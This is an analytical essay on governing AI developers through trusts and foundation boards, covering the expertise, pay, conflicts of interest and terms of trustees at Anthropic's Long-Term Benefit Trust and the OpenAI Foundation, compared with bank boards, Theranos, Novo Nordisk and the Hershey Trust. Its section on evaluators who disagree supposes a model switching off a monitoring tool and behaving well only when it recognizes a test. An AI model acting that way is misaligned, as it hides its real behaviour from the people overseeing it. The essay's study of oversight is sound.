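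Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, worried that the trust had lost its two AI safety experts, might not replace them with other safety experts, and was choosing directors from outside the field. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's introduction to the trust, listed AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment in July 2026, it summarized the trustees' experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics.

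Anthropic argues for trustees with varied expertise because powerful AI will cause several kinds of trouble, and specialists in model behaviour understand only some of them. When Cuéllar joined, Shah said the trust needed people who understood how AI affects the balance of power between countries (Anthropic, 2026). Daniela Amodei wanted Bernanke's help in anticipating what AI will do to workers and economies. These are good reasons to consult a diplomat or an economist, but weaker reasons to give one a vote on whether a model is safe to train. Still, trustees who ignored war and unemployment would also misjudge the stakes.

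The trust's main power is to choose directors, and its membership suits that job fairly well. People who have run large institutions know how to interview a director and spot a weak one. They would be less well equipped to decide whether to veto the development of a particular model. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a governance body rather than a safety body, and he expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. If he is right, the trust's lack of AI safety experts will matter more over time.

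The appointment of the latest two trustees partly answers this criticism. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post noted in 2026 that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of human extinction from superintelligent AI. So he seems to take catastrophic risk seriously, even if he cannot test a model for it.

Stubbs is closer to technical expertise. He helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence. Kahn reported that Stubbs had recently written about how to keep research reproducible when an AI model can give different answers to the same question. A scientist with that background can question the statistics in a safety report. But his field is not alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their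 developers intend.

### Why so few people qualify

Training a frontier model takes more computing power than any university can afford, so most people who have done it learned how at an AI developer. Nonprofit evaluators need developers' cooperation to access unreleased models.

Even Stubbs had a link to Anthropic before he joined the trust. He had advised Harvard's largest faculty on AI and helped get its members access to Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). His successor as adviser had spent the previous year on leave, working with Anthropic. At Harvard, a computer scientist also holds a job at OpenAI, and a physicist does AI research for Google. Helping a university obtain an AI model is a much weaker tie than owning stock. But excluding every scientist who has dealt with a leading developer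 would rule out many of the people who know the technology best.

Paul Christiano's career shows how scarce such people are. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center. In April 2024 he left the LTBT to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates models and has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. According to the Foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, though Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined that board too.

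The LTBT lost its alignment researcher when Christiano joined the government. The government has now lost his help with model evaluations because a developer's oversight committee needed the same skills. He is staying on as a senior government adviser, but must keep out of everything to do with OpenAI and out of all model evaluations, whichever company built the model.

Christiano is an independent-minded appointee. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he put the risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which barred criticism of the company, and that he owns no stock in it.

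Some of his peers were dismayed anyway. One, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, announced his resignation from a shared research community over the appointment because he believed such ties had led safety researchers, himself included, to act with less integrity. Another commenter considered any technical job at OpenAI unethical but thought a board seat defensible. Reactions like these shrink the pool of candidates further, since an expert who accepts a seat may lose standing among the colleagues whose support a trustee would need in a dispute.

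The OpenAI Foundation has done more than Anthropic to find technical members. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, directed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University when OpenAI announced his appointment in 2024, and he researches how to make models robust against attack. With Christiano, the committee has two members who can challenge the company's researchers on technical questions.

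### Experts on bank boards

The best evidence on whether experts make cautious overseers comes from banking. After the 2008 crisis, many reformers blamed directors for not understanding what their banks were buying. If the reformers were right, banks with more financial experts on their boards should have taken fewer foolish risks.

Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010), in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, tested this on US banks and other lenders with more than $1 billion in assets. Their sample included 193 to 322 firms a year from 2003 to 2008. They counted an independent director as a financial expert if the director worked in finance, taught a subject such as accounting or economics, or invested professionally. On average, these experts made up 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008.

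The results contradicted the reformers. In the years before the crisis, banks with more experts had more volatile share prices, a common measure of risk. Among larger banks, those with more experts also held less capital to absorb losses. From January 2007 to December 2008, the average bank stock in the sample lost about 40%. When the share of experts was one standard deviation higher, roughly the typical gap between banks, the loss was about 5% worse.

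That second finding is less solid than the first. When Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, controlled for how much each bank had lent on property and how it funded itself, the link between experts and losses disappeared for the full sample, though it persisted among the larger half of the banks. They also warned that banks inclined to take risks might have recruited more experts. They found, however, that the pattern did not seem to result from powerful chief executives choosing friendly experts.

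In *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, a summary of the research, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2011) suggested two reasons why financial experts on a board might favour risk, but did not test them. One is that the experts understood their duty to shareholders. Shareholders keep the gains from a risky bet, while creditors or the government may bear part of the loss, so a director who serves shareholders faithfully may favour the bet. The other is that people who work with complex products every day stop fearing them.

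If duty to shareholders made the experts bold, trustees who own no stock and owe their duty to a safety mission would probably be less bold. But if familiarity made them bold, an AI researcher with no financial stake could still be too relaxed about a dangerous model.

A little evidence supports the familiarity explanation. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck studied 200 German cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009 in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (2015). They found that banks whose boards had more financial expertise took more risk and performed no better. Cooperative banks belong to their members and have no traded shares, so stockholder pressure is a less convincing explanation there. The researchers suspected that overconfidence led to the extra risk.

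German research on larger banks suggests the opposite. Harald Hau and Marcel Thum scored 593 supervisory board members at the country's 29 largest banks on 14 features of their careers, such as whether they had ever worked in banking. Banks with more financially competent boards lost less in the crisis, relative to their assets, according to VoxEU's *Board incompetence and subprime crisis*. The state-owned Landesbanken, many of whose board members were politicians, did worst. These banks held 21% of the German market's assets but suffered 43% of its write-downs. But state banks differ from private ones in their business as well as their boards, so their directors may not have caused all of the extra losses.

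Hau, Radach and Thum (2024) reviewed the later research in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* and concluded that competent boards usually go with better results. But their list of the most relevant studies omits Minton and colleagues and Froneberg and colleagues, and many of the studies on it measure profits, which can look excellent until a crash.

The findings are compatible, because a board of local politicians can miss a danger that a board of financiers might see and accept. Expertise probably makes directors better at pursuing whatever goal they have, without making them more careful. Minton and colleagues also cite Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, who found that large US banks with the strongest risk management did better in the crisis. So employing experts to limit risk may help more than putting experts on the board and hoping they will be cautious.

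### Theranos and its famous directors

Around 2014, none of the directors of Theranos had made a career in laboratory testing, though the Californian company promised to run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood. The board included two former secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, a former defence secretary, William Perry, and a retired general, James Mattis. Two other directors had medical backgrounds. Bill Frist, a former senator, had been a heart surgeon, and William Foege, an epidemiologist, had run the US Centers for Disease Control. Investors valued the company at about $9 billion in 2014. In October 2015 John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company's own device handled only a small fraction of its tests. In 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

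Shultz had an unusually good chance to catch the fraud. His grandson Tyler worked at Theranos, saw that the company was mishandling its quality checks, and told him so in 2014. Holmes reassured Shultz that nothing was wrong. He had negotiated with the Soviet Union but could not assess a dispute about laboratory results, so he had to decide whom to trust, and he believed Holmes.

Better-informed directors might not have saved the company. Holmes held nearly all the votes by then, so they could not have removed her against her will. In 2008, an earlier board with more business experience learned that her sales forecasts were unrealistic and decided to replace her as chief executive. Those directors understood the problem well enough, but by Carreyrou's account it took her only about two hours to talk them out of replacing her.

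### Novo Nordisk's former chief executive

Few outside overseers know a company as well as its former chief executive. An industrial foundation owns part of the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk and holds about three-quarters of the votes. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chairs the foundation, was Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016.

By late 2025 the company had lost much of its lead in weight-loss drugs to the American firm Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak. The foundation wanted to replace much of the board at once, while the board preferred to add some new members and keep some continuity. They could not agree, and in October 2025 the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced that they would leave. On November 14, shareholders elected the foundation's candidates, with Sørensen as chair.

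Sørensen's main complaint was that the board had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market. A foundation chaired by a retired judge could also have outvoted everyone else, because the votes came with the shares, but it might have hesitated to overrule experienced directors on a question about selling drugs to Americans. Inside knowledge probably gave Sørensen the confidence to act, which overseers often lack.

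The drawback was that one man now led both the company and the body that oversees it. If the new strategy fails, the foundation's chair will have to judge his own work. A former chief executive may also be lenient with practices he introduced or people he promoted. An AI developer would face the same problem if its retired head of research became a trustee. That person would know where to look for problems, but would also have approved many of the methods that caused them.

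It is hard to tell from the results so far whether Sørensen was right. *Flere end ventet forsvandt i Novo Nordisks store fyringsrunde* (Schmidt and Frovst, 2026) reports that Novo Nordisk has finished cutting the 9,000 jobs it announced in autumn 2025, and that its Danish workforce shrank by far more than planned. But the new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, had announced the cuts before the board changed. The foundation also wanted its company to compete harder, so the case is weaker evidence about overseers who want a company to stop.

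Another Danish foundation, the Lundbeck Foundation, found a compromise between inside knowledge and independence when it chose Novo Nordisk's departing finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, as its next chief executive (B.T., *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden*, 2026). The foundation owns a large stake in the drug company Lundbeck, and Knudsen knows the industry without having run the company he will help to oversee. Christiano similarly brought knowledge of the AI industry to the OpenAI Foundation from Anthropic's trust, although he had also worked at OpenAI. An AI developer could look for trustees among people who have left its rivals and sold their stock.

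### When two teams of evaluators disagree

Suppose five trustees, none of them an AI researcher, must decide whether a developer may release a new model. The developer's evaluators report that the model solved 5% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, well below the limit. An outside team reports that it solved 64% of the same tasks.

Both teams could be correct, because the company's team may have given the model one try per task and the outside team 20. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent try, it has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of solving it at least once in 20 tries.

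The right figure depends on the attacker. Someone who can keep trying unnoticed can use all 20 attempts, whereas a single failure might expose someone attacking a well-guarded network. Lay trustees can decide which case worries them more, and a national security specialist such as Fontaine may do so better than an engineer. But someone first has to ask how many tries each team allowed. A competent staff member would ask, and Stubbs probably would too.

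Other disagreements are harder to settle. If the model switched off a monitoring tool during a test, the company's team might blame a badly worded instruction, while the outsiders might think the model was trying to hide something. More tests may not help, because a model that can recognize a test might behave well just for the test. Trustees who cannot follow the argument will have to go by the two teams' reputations and manner, much as Shultz did, and they will probably know the company's team better.

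When teams disagree about whether a model is dangerous, the trustees can ask how likely the danger would have to be to justify a halt, rather than which team is right. Suppose halting a safe model does 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous one does 50. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected harm is 1 − *p* from halting and 50*p* from releasing. Halting is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%.

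This helps lay trustees because they no longer have to pick a winner. They still have to choose the 50, which is a judgement about catastrophic risk. Because the threshold is so low, they must also be able to tell a 1% risk from a 10% one, or any nervous evaluator could halt any model. If false alarms became frequent, the trustees might start ignoring the rule. Estimating *p* takes technical knowledge, and trustees without it would have to accept someone else's estimate.

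A body of five should therefore include at least two members with real technical knowledge of AI. A lone expert would tend to decide every technical question, since the others would have no basis for disagreeing. When that expert was absent or recused, nobody left would be equipped to judge those questions. Two experts could check each other's judgments. The bank studies are a reason not to give experts the majority, because people who work with a danger every day may grow used to it. The other three seats could go to people with a record of judging large risks or making hard decisions under pressure.

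The trustees should also be able to require each team to repeat the other's test and to say beforehand what result would change its mind. Lay trustees can insist on this without understanding the details, and a team's refusal is useful information.

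## Pay and conflicts of interest

A trustee who understands that a model is dangerous may still have something to lose by stopping it. Founders usually try to prevent this by requiring trustees to be financially disinterested. Read strictly, the rule bars them from owning shares in the company or in its rivals, which would probably gain if the company paused. But a trustee who owns no shares can still have good reason to keep the company's managers happy.

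### Five conflicts

| Conflict | What the trustee may lose by stopping a model | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the company | Part of the shares' value | A ban on owning them, which also covers the trustee's household |
| Fees for serving | Future fees, if the vote costs the trustee the seat | A fixed fee that the trustee keeps even after removal |
| Future employment | A job that the company might have offered | A waiting period before the company may hire a former trustee |
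| Funding of the trustee's own organisation | Grants or contracts from the company or its shareholders | Disclosure, abstention or a ban on new funding |
| Seats on both the controlling and the controlled board | Face, because the trustee may already have approved the model as a company director | Separate membership |

Share ownership is the easiest conflict of interest to measure. If a trustee owns $1 million of the company's stock and expects a halt to cut the price by 20%, they would expect voting for the halt to cost them $200,000.

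Since Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its trustees have also been able to acquire a small stake by accident, through a fund that buys the whole market. If a trustee has $1 million in such a fund and Anthropic makes up 2% of it, a 20% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost the trustee $4,000, which is too little to worry about. Shares in Amazon or Google are a harder case because both companies own large stakes in Anthropic and also sell it computing power.

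The other conflicts are harder to value, and a ban on shares does not address them. For example, nobody can say what a job offer that hasn't been made is worth, and a trustee hoping for one may not admit it.

### How much to pay

If the fee is too low, the company gets little of the trustees' time. Unpaid seats suit people who are rich, retired or employed by somebody who lets them spend time on the role. Two of the LTBT's four trustees in late October 2026, Neil Buddy Shah and Richard Fontaine, also ran large nonprofits. People with such jobs can attend meetings and read a summary, but they will struggle to spend a day a week going through test results.

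A high fee buys more of a trustee's time but also gives the trustee a reason to protect the seat. A trustee who earns $600,000 a year and hopes to stay for another five years has $3 million at stake in any vote that might end the appointment. That could easily matter more than a modest holding of shares. The pressure can come from fellow trustees as well as from managers. At the LTBT, the other trustees decide each year whether to keep a member, so a member who values the fee has a reason not to annoy them.

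The conditions attached to a trustee's fee probably matter more than its size. If the company has promised to pay for the whole term, even if the trustee is removed early, nobody can use the money as a threat. The promise is safer still if the money is held outside the company. In 2019 Facebook put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund its Oversight Board. The legal scholar Kate Klonick reported in the *New Yorker* in 2021 that the board's members earned six-figure pay for about 15 hours of work a week. The company could not cut the pay of a member who ruled against it. But the money was only enough for a few years, and the company added another $150 million in 2022. Members who wanted the board to survive therefore still had some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

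An AI developer could avoid this by putting enough money into a fund at the start. Five trustees paid $300,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year. A $50 million fund that earned 3% a year after inflation could pay them indefinitely.

Paying trustees in shares could reward them for risking a catastrophe, because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, however many other people get hurt. Suppose releasing a model has a 95% chance of raising the share price by 20% and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that makes the shares worthless. On average, the shares would end up worth 1.14 times their old value (0.95 × 1.2), so a trustee who cared only about the money would vote for the release. Barring trustees from selling their shares for ten years might make them more careful, since they would lose heavily if a model caused a disaster that ruined the company, but their losses would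 still be limited to the value of their shares.

Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that companies often pay directors in shares to align them with stockholders. That is the wrong incentive for a trustee, who must sometimes make decisions that stockholders oppose. Paying trustees a bonus for every model they halt would be no better, because it would reward false alarms.

### What Anthropic's trustees receive

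Anthropic said in July 2026 that the LTBT's trustees hold no equity in the company, take no share of its profits and are paid only for their time and service. Its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), also describes them as financially disinterested.

Anthropic did not disclose the size of the trustees' fee when it introduced the trust in 2023, or when it announced the appointments of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Ben Bernanke in 2026. In those announcements, it also did not say who sets the fee, whether the ban on equity extends to a trustee's spouse, or whether trustees may buy shares on the day they leave.

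Anthropic presumably pays the trustees' fees. The trust's shares carry no economic rights, so the trust doesn't profit when the company does well, but it also has no income of its own. If Anthropic's managers also set the fees, they would decide the pay of the people who can replace most of their board.

Trustees can also do other work for the company. Bernanke is to contribute to Anthropic's research on how AI affects the economy. That is a sensible use of a Nobel laureate in economics, and Anthropic's phrase "time and service" is broad enough to cover payment for it. But a trustee who works on projects with the company's staff becomes something of a colleague. It would be easy to bar the company from paying separately for such work.

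The bigger gap is that Anthropic has stated its rule on equity only for the trustees, not for the directors they elect. The trustees cannot halt a model themselves, so halting one over the chief executive's objections would depend on those directors' votes. If the directors own company stock, the trustees' lack of a financial stake affects the decision only indirectly. Directors can also have business conflicts, and loops presumed that Jay Kreps resigned from the board because of a conflict of interest.

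### Fees and seats at the Hershey Trust

The Hershey Trust in Pennsylvania has perhaps had more trouble over trustees' pay than any other body that controls a large company. The chocolate maker Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine founded a boarding school for orphaned boys in 1909, and in 1918 he gave its trust his shares in the chocolate business. The school now teaches and houses about 2,000 children from poor families for free. The trustee is a company, the Hershey Trust Company, whose directors choose their own successors. Largely the same people run the school and control the chocolate business, the Hershey Company, through a class of stock with ten votes a share.

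In 2002 more than half of the trust's wealth, then over $5 billion, was in the stock of this one company. The state attorney general's office had raised the need to diversify, and the trustees decided to look for a buyer. When the plan became public in July, residents, workers and former pupils protested because they expected a new owner to close plants in the town of Hershey. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked the county court to intervene, and on September 4 a judge temporarily blocked any sale.

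The chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion anyway. On September 17 the trustees voted ten to seven to refuse it and end the auction. Many of them left the board soon after, and the state legislature passed a law making it harder for such a trust to sell a controlling stake. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), estimated that canceling the sale cost Hershey's shareholders, including the school's trust, about $2.7 billion.

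The trustees had a sound reason to sell, since a school should not depend on the price of one stock, but they gave way to a court, a politician and furious townspeople. Having no financial interest would not have protected them from any of these, so it would be unfair to blame the outcome on their fees.

Trustees' pay became the main complaint in the following years. A trustee could sit on the boards of the trust company and the school, and also of the Hershey Company or a third business that ran the town's amusement park and hotels. Several of these seats came with separate pay, and by about 2010 a few people who held more than one were earning several hundred thousand dollars a year. The attorney general's office investigated the trustees' pay and their purchase of a loss-making golf course for well above its appraised value. The inquiry ended in 2013 with an agreement to limit pay and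 conflicts of interest, and with no finding that anyone had broken the law.

In early 2016 the attorney general's office accused the trustees of violating that agreement by paying themselves too much and staying too long. In a settlement that July, the trustees accepted a cap on their pay and a ten-year limit on service, and several of the longest-serving members agreed to leave. The food company Mondelez was trying to buy Hershey for about $23 billion that summer, so the trustees had to consider the company's future while negotiating over their own seats.

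Nobody has shown that the fees changed how the trustees voted on a sale. The case is better evidence of how pay grows when people choose their own successors, have a say in their own fees and can hold several seats. A cap on the fee for each seat would not have been enough. The cap has to cover everything a trustee receives from the trust, the company and any business the trustee controls.

Stopping the growth also took an outsider with legal power, whose first attempt failed. A state attorney general supervises charities such as the Hershey Trust. The LTBT's enforcers are Anthropic and its larger stockholders, who might object to an expensive trustee but would have less reason to if the trustee were comfortable and agreeable.

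### From trustee to executive

Cuéllar joined the LTBT on January 21, 2026, while he was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. According to Anthropic's announcement, he planned to leave Carnegie in July and return to Stanford University to run a research centre and a scholarship programme. Anthropic still listed him as a trustee when it announced Bernanke's appointment in July. Dastin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* that the company named him its first chief global affairs officer on August 4.

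There is an innocent explanation. Anthropic had a difficult relationship with the Trump administration and wanted somebody who knew government, and Cuéllar had served under three presidents. Working together for six months may have convinced both sides that he was right for the job.

The conflict exists even if everyone behaved well. Anthropic and Cuéllar must have discussed the job before August 4, and a trustee who is discussing a job has a reason to please the future employer. The public doesn't know when the talks began, whether he told the other trustees at once, or whether he stopped voting. The remaining trustees and anyone who joins later now know that a seat on the trust can lead to a senior post at one of the world's most valuable companies. An executive there could normally expect stock, which a trustee may not own.

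Either the LTBT had no waiting period or somebody waived it. Other professions treat waiting periods as a basic precaution. Since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, US law has barred an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year. Federal officials must also stay out of any matter that affects an employer they are negotiating a job with, and many senior officials may not lobby their old agency for at least a year after they leave.

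A trust could combine the two ideas. Trustees would have to tell the other trustees as soon as they discussed a job with the company, and would stop voting and receiving confidential papers from that day. The company would promise not to hire any trustee for a fixed period after the trustee left. It makes sense to bind the company, because the trust still has power over it after the trustee leaves. The promise should also cover consulting work, or the company could take on a former trustee as an adviser and make them an executive when the period ended.

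Under a two-year waiting period, Cuéllar could not have joined Anthropic before August 2028. An AI company could change its plans several times in two years, so neither side could count on the job still being there. A one-year period would deter fewer good candidates but would be easier to wait out, especially for someone with a comfortable university post.

The waiting period mainly burdens technical experts. A former judge can work in many other places, but a young researcher who wants to work on frontier models has only a few possible employers, and might refuse a trustee's seat that closed off one of them. The company could make the rule easier to accept by paying former trustees during the wait. That seems better than shortening the wait, provided the amount is fixed before they become trustees. If the trustees can waive the rule for a colleague, they should at least have to publish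 their reasons.

### When the money goes to the trustee's employer

Jason Matheny left the LTBT in December 2023 because the policy work of RAND, the institute he ran, created a potential conflict of interest or the appearance of one.

Governments ask RAND what rules AI companies should follow, and some of those rules would hurt or help Anthropic. In the month Matheny left, Brendan Bordelon reported in *Politico* that RAND had helped to shape President Biden's executive order on AI and had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic.

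Matheny acted as a careful trustee should by resigning before anyone could point to a decision that the conflict had affected. Anthropic handled the news less well. Outside critics learned of the resignation only months later, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that the company had not announced it sooner. The resignation also deprived the trust of one of its two experts on AI risk. If the conflict concerned only a few policy questions, Matheny could perhaps have stayed and abstained on those.

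Money from a shareholder to a trustee's employer is a subtler conflict than a job offer. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also funded Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, Kanika Bahl's Evidence Action and Fontaine's think tank. None of these trustees would have gained personally from a rise in Anthropic's value, but heads of nonprofits worry a great deal about upsetting a major donor. However, Open Philanthropy had been funding research on the dangers of AI since before Anthropic existed, and might well have approved of a trustee who stopped a dangerous model.

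Coefficient Giving funds so much AI safety research that barring every trustee whose organisation takes its money would be a mistake, because it would exclude many of the people best able to do the job. Requiring trustees to disclose the funding would be much less of a burden. A trust could still reasonably refuse trustees whose organisations take money from the AI developer itself.

Universities often pay the AI company rather than receive money from it. Harvard buys access to Claude, and Christopher Stubbs remains on a faculty committee on generative AI there, according to The Harvard Crimson. The university had announced a month earlier that part of a $150 million investment in research would go towards wider access to commercial AI models. Stubbs could therefore have a say in whether his university buys more from the company he helps to oversee. The conflict is mild and mostly a concern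 for Harvard, and he can deal with it by leaving the room when the committee discusses suppliers.

### OpenAI's overlapping boards

When the OpenAI Foundation and its company took their present form in October 2025, every foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was on both.

Suppose that in March the company's board approves a plan to launch a powerful model, and in May the foundation's safety committee receives worrying test results. To stop the launch, committee members who also sit on the company's board would have to overrule a plan they had supported two months earlier, and explain this to fellow directors they will meet again the following week. They would also have spent those two months hearing about the revenue the model was going to bring in.

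Ellen Aprill had this temptation in mind when she criticised the overlap. She thinks the 2025 settlement with the attorneys general improved on earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to know how well a company is governed when the law requires it to publish so little.

The foundation also has a financial interest, because it owns 26% of OpenAI. That stake was worth about $130 billion at the $500 billion valuation investors put on the company in October 2025. If a halt lowered the company's value by a tenth, the foundation would lose $13 billion that it could have spent on medical research or other good works. Its directors are allowed to consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety, but they could persuade themselves that keeping $13 billion for charity serves the mission. Anthropic's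 design is better in this respect, because the LTBT loses nothing if the share price falls.

Directors who sit on the boards of both the foundation and the company have advantages. They know what the company is planning, they can act without waiting for another board to brief them, and they make serious conflict between the two boards unlikely. A foundation whose directors all came from outside might learn of a dangerous model only when the company chose to mention it.

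OpenAI's remedy is meant to keep the first of these advantages. Kolter chairs the safety committee and sits only on the foundation's board, but the agreement with California's attorney general lets him attend the company's board meetings as an observer, so he can hear about a plan without having voted for it. Christiano has the same position.

The weakness is that a chair has only one vote. When the restructuring took effect, the committee's other three members, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, all sat on both boards. If all three are still members, they can outvote Kolter and Christiano by three to two. The obvious next step would be to give a majority on the committee to people without a seat on the company's board, and OpenAI would need to find only one or two more.

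### Separate boards in Denmark

The best statistical evidence on separation comes from Denmark's industrial foundations. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar at Yale, and Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, studied 113 companies that such foundations owned, using data from 2003 to 2008.

For each company they built an index of "managerial distance", which measures how separate the foundation's leadership is from the company's. A foundation scores low if its directors also run the company, and higher if most of them are different people. Companies at a greater distance from their foundations performed better financially, as measured by accounting returns such as profit relative to assets.

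This is surprising at first, because the foundations' directors had little to gain personally from higher profits. Hansmann and Thomsen explain it by arguing that distance puts directors in the position of an owner. People who help run a company identify with its managers and tend to accept their excuses, while people who see it from outside judge it by its results and find it easier to replace a manager who falls short. If that is right, trustees who stay off a developer's board may also find it easier to say no to its chief executive. By this standard, Novo Nordisk's foundation took a risk in 2025 when its chair also became the company's chair.

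But the causation could run the other way. A company that prospers and grows may hire professional managers and appoint a separate board because it can afford to.

Profit is also a poor test of a safety veto. A trustee who rightly stops a dangerous model lowers the company's profit that year, and the accounts don't show the disaster that was avoided. Wrongly approving the model may make the trustee look excellent for years. Six years of data on breweries, drug makers and engineering firms are weak evidence about overseers whose most important decision might come once in a decade.

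Hansmann and Thomsen's explanation might even be an argument against separating trustees from an AI developer. If distance makes overseers focus on what they can measure from outside, trustees could end up watching revenue and market share, because those are the figures they understand. The Danish directors could follow a company from afar by reading its audited accounts. There are no equivalent accounts of an AI model's safety, so trustees who keep their distance have to rely much more on what the developer's staff choose to tell them.

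## Terms of office, removal and override

Instead of persuading the trustees to allow a model they have stopped, people who want to release it can wait for the trustees' terms to end, remove some trustees early, or use an override to reverse the decision or take away the trustees' powers.

A term is the period a trustee serves before the seat comes up again. A renewable term allows the trustee to serve another, which gives whoever decides on the renewal some hold over the trustee. Staggered terms end in different years, so nobody can replace the whole body at once. Under removal at will, whoever can dismiss a trustee needs no reason. Under removal for cause, the reason must be on a list, which might include fraud, long illness and failure to attend meetings.

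A one-year renewable term lets the other trustees remove a colleague almost at will, with a wait of up to 12 months, even if the rules allow dismissal only for cause. The colleague leaves when the term ends unless the others vote to renew it, and they don't need a reason not to. To remove a trustee appointed for life, somebody has to organise a dismissal, which usually means giving a reason and winning a vote.

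### Short renewable terms or one long term

Short renewable terms make it easier to correct a bad choice. Interviews and references don't reveal everything, and some trustees will turn out to be lazy or unable to do the job. When a short term ends, the other trustees can decline to reappoint someone without accusing them of anything. Short terms also suit a field that changes quickly, since a researcher who left a developer in 2023 may know little about how it tests models in 2026. Busy people are also more likely to agree to serve for one year than for six.

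Renewable terms put pressure on trustees who object. Suppose that in May only one trustee wants to stop a release, and her term ends in June. She knows that her colleagues are tired of the argument, so if she wants to stay, she has a reason to drop it even if nobody threatens her.

International courts provide some evidence that renewable terms affect decisions. Judges of the European Court of Human Rights used to serve six-year terms and could be re-elected only if their own governments nominated them again. The political scientist Erik Voeten found in *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008) that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own government when it was a party to the case. Since 2010 the judges have served a single nine-year term, which the member states introduced to strengthen the judges' independence.

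The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body had seven members, who served four-year terms and could serve a second if every member state agreed. In 2016 the United States refused to reappoint Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean lawyer, citing its disagreement with decisions he had taken part in. It later blocked all new appointments. In December 2019 the body fell below the three members it needed to hear an appeal and stopped working.

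At a self-perpetuating body, a trustee's colleagues decide whether to renew their term. Colleagues are likely to be kinder than a government that has lost a case, but they may also be the people the trustee has annoyed by objecting. It is hard for them to tell a trustee who keeps raising safety concerns they reject from one who is difficult to work with.

A single long term removes any motive for trustees to please the people who would decide on renewal. Judges of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, for example, serve up to 12 years and cannot have a second term. However, a poorly chosen trustee may stay for years, and a good one has to leave when the term ends. Long terms also give the first appointments more weight, because a developer's board that picks five trustees for 12 years each decides who will oversee the company long after its current models are obsolete.

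Removal for cause deals with the worst appointments, such as a trustee who takes a bribe, but not with a trustee who is merely timid, because a clause that allowed dismissal for poor judgement would cover anyone who disagreed with the majority. It also matters who decides whether there is cause. In August 2025 President Trump announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, whom the law protects from removal except for cause. He accused her of mortgage fraud, which she denied, and a federal judge kept her in office while she fought the dismissal. The law would not have protected her if the president alone could decide whether there was cause.

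One compromise would be a probationary year followed by a single five-year term. The other trustees could dismiss a newcomer at the end of that year, but to remove one later they would need a cause that a court or outside panel accepted. With five trustees and staggered terms, an average of about 0.8 trustees (5 × 1/6) would be on probation at any time, compared with all five under one-year renewable terms.

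### One-year terms at Anthropic

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can renew their one-year terms without limit, as Zinner reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) from the final prospectus. A majority of the trustees makes each appointment after notifying the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board, so the founders cannot directly punish a trustee who opposes them.

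Trustees can end a colleague's service. On a full body of five, three who agree could let the other two go within a year and choose their replacements, which would turn a three-to-two split into a unanimous body. When one seat is empty, as in autumn 2026, the remaining four can split evenly. If a renewal needs a majority, two trustees are then enough to end a colleague's service, unless the rules let that person stay until a successor arrives.

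There is no public sign that this has happened. Three of the five trustees who had left by October 2026 did so because of conflicts of interest or new jobs, and nobody has reported that colleagues forced out the other two. Anthropic could also defend short terms as a sensible start for an untested institution, because its designers could not know in 2023 what sort of person would do the job well, although that argument weakens with each year the trust operates.

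### Who can take the trustees to court

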